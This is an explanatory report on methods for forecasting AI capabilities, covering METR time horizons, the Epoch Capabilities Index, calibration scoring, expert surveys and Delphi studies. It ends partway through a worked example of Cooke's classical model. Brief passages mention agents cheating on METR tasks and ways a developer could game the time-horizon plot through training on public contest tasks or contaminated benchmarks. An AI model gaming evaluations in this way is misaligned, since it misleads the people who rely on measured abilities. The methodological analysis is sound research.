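# Forecasting AI capabilities by combining trends, expert judgement and scenarios

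## What is being forecast, and what it means to bound it

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, and how far off the estimate might be. Governments want such forecasts for planning, companies for deciding what to build, and safety researchers for judging how much time they have. Most forecasts come from three methods. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it forward. Expert elicitation gathers probabilities or quantities from people, using a fixed procedure meant to limit bias. Scenario writing produces internally consistent descriptions of possible futures, with or without probabilities. Any of the three can give a range instead of a single number, and forecasters often combine them in the hope of getting a better range.

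To judge whether such a range deserves trust, we need to know which event it refers to and how often ranges of that kind should contain the actual outcome. This is a separate question from when a particular system will arrive.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, separates three events that people often conflate when discussing advanced AI. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment occurs when the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when it has large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

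An AI capability can exist without being deployed. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proposed proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

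Forecasts of when an AI capability will arrive and when it will affect society can differ by many years without conflicting. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They would both be right if a laboratory had such a system in 2030 and firms then took fifteen years to rebuild their work around it. The lag was longer for electricity, with productivity gains across US manufacturing trailing its first adoption by two to four decades. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and very capable systems might help with their own introduction. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the lag too, because they can't date the social effects by adding a fixed number of years to the date of the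 capability.

Which event matters depends on the decision. Someone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when a capability will first exist, because it can do harm before anyone sells it. For planning how to retrain workers, watching the labour market is enough.

### AGI and high-level machine intelligence

Even in forecasts of capability alone, the same label can have different meanings. Sarma and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Other definitions in their review are based on pursuing complex goals independently, automating AI research, or matching the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same,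 neither gave a definition or a test. According to the AGI Society, no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in large surveys of AI researchers, seems more precisely defined. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers an earlier survey in the same series, uses the same core wording.

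But other forecasters use the same initials to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which they define differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) draws on a 2019 survey that set a lower bar: machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey set no condition on cost. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts only cognitive tasks, so its threshold could be met before any machine can do physical work such as rewiring a house.

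Small differences in wording can accompany very large differences in forecast dates. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI, but the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. They don't know why, but suggest that some people may have answered about adoption, although the question told them to think about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same substitution when they describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment. In one passage they also pair the HLMI result with an older, easier definition, which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. These are specialists' mistakes in a review that devotes a chapter to definitions, so it is worth checking the wording behind any date before comparing it with another.

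Forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, allow a cleaner comparison. In October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second, so most of the three-year gap presumably comes from the difference in what they were forecasting.

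### Distributions, medians and intervals

A forecaster can express uncertainty as a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible outcomes. The median is the point with half the probability on each side. A forecast interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. An 80% interval usually leaves 10% of the probability below it and 10% above.

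Grace and colleagues built a probability distribution from only three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a gamma cumulative distribution, a smooth curve that climbs from zero towards 100%, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The survey's intervals for individual milestones run from the 25% point to the 75% point. These are 50% intervals, so if the beliefs behind them are sound, the true date should fall outside them about half the time. One chart also has a band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average respondent's view and is not a forecast interval. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because they agreed more. With enough respondents, the survey could measure researchers' average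 belief almost exactly without reducing the uncertainty about when AI will reach these milestones.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen, and about 80% of the 80% intervals contain the outcome.

The best-known score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would give weather forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. For events that either happen or don't, the common modern form is

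Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it gives exactly double and runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose two people forecast the same ten AI milestones, and seven of the ten happen on time. Each forecast is scored by its squared error, so a lower average is better. The first person is well calibrated and gave each milestone a 70% chance, for a score of (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. The second gave each a 95% chance, for a score of (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27, nearly all of it from the three misses. This is worse than the 0.25 that either would have scored by answering 50% every time.

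If a share p of the events happens and a forecaster says q every time, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so claiming more certainty than one has makes the expected score worse.

But calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell wet days from dry ones would do best to say 30% every day, which is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they distinguished between the days. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier also examines, calibration was poor. It rained only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more.

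Weather forecasters make many forecasts and learn each outcome within hours. The first HLMI system will arrive only once, if at all, and whether its date falls inside somebody's 80% interval is almost no evidence of whether 80% was the right number. Trust in that interval has to come from something else, perhaps the forecaster's record on nearer-term questions or the reasoning behind the interval.

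### Where the uncertainty comes from

If a measure of AI ability has been doubling every six to eight months, four more years of that trend would multiply it by between 64 (six doublings of eight months each) and 256 (eight doublings of six months each). This fourfold spread comes from not knowing the doubling time exactly, and the scatter of measurements around the trend adds some more uncertainty. Both kinds of uncertainty are within a model, and more measurements usually shrink them.

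The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential. Growth might level off, or the doubling time might shorten as AI systems speed up research. Doubt about which model is right is called structural uncertainty, and an interval computed from one fitted curve leaves it out. More data of the same kind may not help much, since several curves can fit the past about equally well and diverge only later.

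An ambiguous target can also make a forecast hard to judge, even when the result has been measured. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for themselves. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the benchmark organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast of "Astra's score" would have been right or wrong depending on which figure the forecaster meant, and a better model of AI progress could not have resolved that ambiguity.

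Analysts in other fields make similar distinctions. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a paper on climate policy, separates uncertainty within a model from uncertainty across models, and both from doubt about whether any of the models is adequate. Because of that last doubt, averaging a few curves may not cover structural uncertainty, since the right curve may not be among them. *Don't know, can't know* (2011) likewise has levels for events, parameters and models, plus two for what lies outside the model. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* gives definitions their own place under the "context" of an assessment, meaning what exactly is under study. That question probably deserves more attention in AI forecasting than in most fields, because HLMI can stand for so many things.

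### Forecast intervals and plausible ranges

Some published ranges come with no probability. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, treats four kinds of future as plausible in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026): progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030* (Pathak, 2026) summarises the range as running from a plateau at roughly the capabilities of early 2026 to AI systems that broadly surpass humans.

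A span like this is a plausible range, which runs from one extreme scenario to the other. The people who produce it think the outcome will probably fall inside but don't give a probability, so nobody can check whether the range is well calibrated. An 80% forecast interval can be checked over many forecasts, because the outcome should fall outside it about one time in five. A plausible range also doesn't assign probabilities to what it contains, so four scenarios don't get a 25% chance each, and the middle of the range isn't necessarily the most likely outcome. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* states that its five scenarios "are not predictions."

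A planner needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on preparing for the worst of the listed futures, but not to choose a policy that holds up in all of them. A narrow interval and a wide plausible range for the same future can be consistent if the interval assumes one model is correct and the range does not.

### The three methods

Trend extrapolation fits a chosen type of curve to dated measurements, such as the computing power used in training, benchmark scores, or time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a set success rate). It produces a value for a future date, or a date for crossing some threshold, usually with an interval. The method accounts for uncertainty from noise and parameters, but it covers structural uncertainty only if the forecaster tries more than one type of curve.

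In expert elicitation, a group of people answer a carefully worded question under a set procedure. Each person gives a number or a distribution, and the answers are often summarized for the group as a whole. In Delphi, a well-known procedure developed at RAND in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and comments, and then answer again. Elicitation can account for structural uncertainty because an expert can weigh several models at once, along with considerations that nobody has put into an equation. Whoever writes the question must also choose a definition of the target, though respondents may still interpret it differently.

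Scenario planning took shape at RAND in the same decade, with roots in military war games. Planners start with current trends and the things they are most unsure about, then develop a small set of scenarios by choosing different assumptions for each and working out what would follow. Each scenario can rest on a different view of how AI progress works, so the method directly addresses the choice of model. It also makes the target more concrete, because each scenario has to include what the systems can do, who uses them and with what results. In the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, the open questions include how much autonomy people will grant AI systems, whether AI will replace or complement workers, and how far countries will cooperate.

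## Extrapolating capability trends

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a metric with dated past values, transforms it so that its past growth looks like a straight line, fits the line, extends it to the date of interest, and adds error bands. The arithmetic is simple. Most disputes about the results concern the choice of metric or whether growth will keep following the line.

### Choosing a metric

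Early long-range forecasts mostly extrapolated inputs such as computing power, because nobody had a measure of ability that covered decades of AI systems. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several biological estimates, or anchors, of how much computation it would take to train such a system. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, around 10^24 operations, and the highest was that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10^41. Cotra weighted the anchors, then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when a developer could afford the training. The median forecast was around 2050, which Cotra revised to 2040 two years later. The input trends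 were fairly regular, but it was hard to convert computation into ability, and the anchors differed by seventeen orders of magnitude.

Extrapolating outputs, such as test scores, avoids that conversion. But every model from five years ago would have scored zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, and every new model may soon get full marks on it. Time horizons became popular partly because they put models released many years apart on one axis.

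### Transforming, fitting and extending

For a quantity with no upper limit, forecasters usually take the logarithm, because exponential growth is then a straight line. The equation for a time horizon is

h(t) = h0 · 2^((t − t0)/d)

where h0 is the horizon at a starting date t0 and d is the doubling time. In base-2 logarithms this becomes log2 h(t) = log2 h0 + (t − t0)/d. A linear regression of the logged horizons on the models' release dates therefore has a slope of 1/d. Forecasters of the frontier fit only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, since cheaper or weaker releases would pull the line down.

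Percentage scores can't grow exponentially for long, so they need a different transformation, the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20% one year and 50% the next. A straight line through the raw scores reaches 80% in the third year and an impossible 110% in the fourth. A straight line through the logits also reaches 80% in the third year, but 94% in the fourth. Fitting a line to the logits still assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, even a flawless model will score only about 95%, and the fitted curve will overshoot.

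### How METR measures a time horizon

The time-horizon method comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

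P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and results vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

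In the original data, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) then enlarged the task set in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. It combined the oldest models' earlier results with the new ones instead of retesting those models, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

### The November 2026 trend

Progress is now much faster than that. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

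Starting from 27 hours, the formula gives these results for twelve months later:

- With a 3.6-month doubling time: 27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.
- With the older 7-month doubling time: 27 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 89 hours, or a little over two weeks.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of nine after two, when they reach roughly 2,740 and 290 hours.

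The new and old task sets are not strictly comparable. The same model might have a different horizon on each, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change of test. As a rough check, growth from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings. Over the twenty months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months but much closer to that than to one every seven. The 89-hour figure combines a starting point from the new task set (27 hours) with a slope from the old one (the 7-month doubling time), so it is better read as a scenario in which growth returns to its old rate than as a second measurement.

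### Error bands

An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. In November 2026, the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human completion times as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, as expected if the people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they double.

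If the 27-hour figure were too high by a factor of 2.3, the forecast would run a constant four months or so late at the current rate. An error in the slope would instead make the forecast less accurate every month. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would affect the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose quick times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are.

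Even a perfectly measured trend becomes less certain with distance. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: at every step it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past steps and forecasts τ steps ahead, the variance of the error is proportional to

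τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the τ future shocks, which are independent, so their variances add. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. Averaging over m past steps leaves a variance of 1/m in that estimate, and the forecast repeats the same error at each of the τ future steps. The total error is τ times as large, so its variance is τ² times as large.

For a random walk with drift estimated from six years of yearly data, the error variance of a forecast one year ahead is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.2, times the variance of a single year's shock. This multiple rises to 4.5 at three years and 12 at six years, when future shocks and error in the estimated drift each contribute half. Beyond six years, most of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift.

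Farmer and Lafond tested the model on historical data for 66 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at past dates, then compared the errors with those the theory predicted. The two matched well once the model allowed for correlation between successive shocks. An ordinary regression band can be much too narrow for this kind of data because it treats each deviation as scatter around a fixed line. In a random walk, an unusually good year permanently raises the starting point for the next one. AI horizons may or may not behave like the costs in that sample, but a forecaster whose error band barely widens over five years should be able to explain why.

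### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to rely less on any single test is to merge many of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and also republishes METR's results in *METR Time Horizons*, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is close to item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

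1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from a large table of scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. Easy benchmarks separate the older models, hard ones separate the newer models, and models tested on both link the two parts of the scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

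*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

The index has risen faster since 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the best scores and found that they rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. In September 2026, it estimated growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's at its release in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, and the latest models score higher than that.

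A steeper trend line does not necessarily mean that AI is improving faster, as *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out. Measuring how much faster requires a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and no measure of AI ability is known to have that property. Going from 130 to 140 on the ECI may be a bigger or smaller gain than going from 160 to 170. Time horizons have the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

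Forecasters can tolerate unequal units to some extent, because predicting when the index will reach 190 only requires that it keep rising regularly. Unequal units are a bigger problem for claims about acceleration. Frontier models passed through Fithian's easy stretch between roughly 2023 and late 2024, which could have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This doesn't explain growth since then, because Fithian found a nearly linear relationship above 30 minutes.

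### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation can make progress appear to have stopped, and it can also make the measurements so noisy that almost any trend would fit.

Most tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly saturated the enlarged task set by the time of METR's February 2026 progress report. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to thirteen months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling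 time. METR later labelled all readings above 16 hours on that task set as unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. METR has done this, but the change broke comparability with its earlier results. A composite scale such as the ECI handles the change more smoothly because it can add new benchmarks while keeping the old ones. Both approaches still require people to keep making enough tasks that the best models fail, and timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

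Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering them. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used benchmarks. They recommend private test sets, questions that change every month, and tests generated when needed. METR keeps some of its tasks private, but this doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the early task set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon considerably by training on such contests. The larger task set makes this harder. A bias, deliberate or accidental, could also produce the whole trend only if it grew steadily across several competing companies.

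### Changes of slope

Forecasters must decide how much history to use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A forecaster who fitted one line to all the years since 2019 would have underestimated progress each time.

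Using only recent data fixes that bias but makes the forecast noisier. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, cutting the history from six years to two raises the variance of a three-year forecast from 4.5 to 7.5. The recent slope may also be temporary. The ECI's bend in 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of training budgets, so companies could expand it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, and progress might slow.

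That argument is reasonable, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. AI systems also now help with AI research, which works against a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent doubling in that company's pace to such help. For a one-year forecast, the recent slope seems the better central guess, with the 7-month rate as a slow case. Neither deserves much confidence over five years.

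### Exponential or faster growth

If doubling times keep getting shorter, the trend is faster than exponential. METR compared several curves in its March 2025 paper and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected the S-shaped logistic curve, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown and without one the curve's ceiling could not be estimated with any precision.

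Those comparisons ended with models from early 2025, and the doubling time has since fallen. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula gives a horizon of about 390 hours after one year, compared with 272 if the doubling time stays constant. After two years, it gives about 37,000 hours, compared with 2,740. After three years, the horizon is infinite, because the doubling times (3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on) add up to only 36 months.

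A system has an infinite horizon if it can do any task a person can, however long, because there is then no task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. An exponential curve never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This argument doesn't give a date, and the data barely constrain how much shorter each doubling time is than the last. Changing that figure from 10% to 5% moves the infinite horizon from three years away to six. Some forecasters therefore model the cause of the acceleration directly, through uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research. An ordinary extrapolation should show both the exponential and the faster curve. They differ by only a factor of 1.4 after one year, so the choice between them has little effect on short forecasts, though it largely determines long ones.

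### Scores and useful work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, since they come with full instructions and can be scored automatically. METR also compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than a colleague who knows the code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of only checking whether it passes the tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

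The November 2026 update included some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, newer models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

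Company data show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its agents perform on its employees' work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such company data with METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier in September is close to METR's 27-hour result, but it also comes from converting ECI scores. Naam calculates that it is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

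The size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which is a large gap but much smaller than 133-fold. Real assignments may include some that nobody could complete as written, and these affect the 80% horizon most. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short ones. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as a possible objection, would make agents look less able than they are, though an employer who wants the work done may not care why an agent failed.

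If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The data cover only a few months at one company, and its employees may have started giving the agents harder work as the agents improved. If the gap keeps widening, though, forecasters can't predict useful work by adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast, and will need a separate trend for each.

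## Structured expert judgement

Forecasters can extend a trend only if someone has measured it. The record of AI systems doing useful work inside companies is a few months long, and AGI has no record, so forecasters also ask experts what they expect. One-off surveys, Delphi studies, Cooke's classical model and standing panels all start by putting the same questions to a group, but they differ in what the organisers do with the first answers.

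### One-off surveys

In a one-off survey, the organisers choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. They send out the questions and combine the answers they receive. Respondents don't see each other's answers, and nobody tests how well they forecast.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times. In 2016, its 352 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a preliminary date of 2059 from 738 respondents, and the final figure was 2060. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people answered nearly identical questions, and the date was 2047. It had moved 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT came out, after moving only one year between 2016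 and 2022. Some of the 13-year change could reflect a different mix of people, because AI Impacts had widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues.

The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, but its results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. The results describe what researchers believed in 2024, when the longest time horizon of any AI system was still under an hour.

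Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) invited researchers in 2023, and only about 15% replied. A reader commenting on the survey suspected that people with little concern about AI risk had not opened it and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest that selection may begin earlier, because people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers. A larger sample from the same population would not fix either problem.

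### Framing effects

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. In 2022 the gap was larger, with dates of 2164 for occupations and 2060 for HLMI. This order makes no sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

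The form of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts gave some respondents probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave others years and asked for the probabilities. People given fixed years tend to make later forecasts, although both groups are describing the same kind of curve, probability over time.

These effects are large compared with the ranges people quote from the survey. The average curve for HLMI takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 50%, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the 50% point by more than 60 years. A range computed from one wording therefore leaves out what may be the survey's largest source of uncertainty.

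One remedy is to combine the two wordings, as Adamczewski (2024) did in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* by giving equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations. The median expert then gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline result gave roughly a 50% chance by 2048, though part of the difference comes from using the median expert instead of an averaged curve. The new range describes only the median expert, and the experts disagreed widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

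Some results depend less on the wording of the question. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only a decade apart. Both 50% dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for occupations, so the direction of the change seems more trustworthy than either date. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, questions about human extinction also got similar answers when worded differently.

### Delphi rounds

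Delphi studies keep the answers anonymous so that a senior or talkative member can't dominate. In 2020, Ross Gruetzemacher and four colleagues used the method to set priorities for research on AI forecasting. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, shares its main title with the 2022 survey paper but is a separate work. They proceeded as follows:

1. They invited 32 experts, mostly in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part.
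2. The participants answered four open questions at any length they liked. Two of these were which questions forecasters should prioritise and which methods they should use.
3. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent everyone the summary for comment.
4. The participants rated each question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and again for feasibility. Twelve of them finished this round.

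Questions near the top of the resulting list included how to validate forecasts that have only partly come due, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the various measures of AI performance are. The participants thought that statistical methods were more promising than judgement, but that judgement could usefully supplement them.

The 2020 study collected only one set of ratings, so nobody could change a rating after seeing other people's. In Delphi studies that repeat the questions, answers usually move closer together with each round. This is an improvement if people change their answers because someone has pointed out a fact they missed. But they may also do so just because they dislike being the outlier, and the range narrows in either case. A narrow range in the last round is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the written comments explain why people changed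 their minds.

The choice of experts also matters more than their number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts, but it concerns risks, not dates. Of the participants whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company. A similar group forecasting capabilities would include few people who have seen unreleased models, but the forecast would also depend less on people with a financial interest in the answer.

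### Cooke's classical model

Surveys and Delphi studies usually give every expert equal weight. Around 1990, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their tested performance. Cooke called it the classical model because it tests an expert's probabilities the way classical statistics tests a hypothesis.

Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If p stands for those expected shares and s for the actual ones, the mismatch between them is

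I = Σ s · ln(s/p)

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. This compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers. If p is the probability the expert's distribution gives to each bin, and r is the bin's share of the background range, the score for one question is Σ p · ln(p/r). The organisers average this score over all the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score.

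Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert gives the same three points for every question.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% point, median, 95% point | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each bin (expected: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
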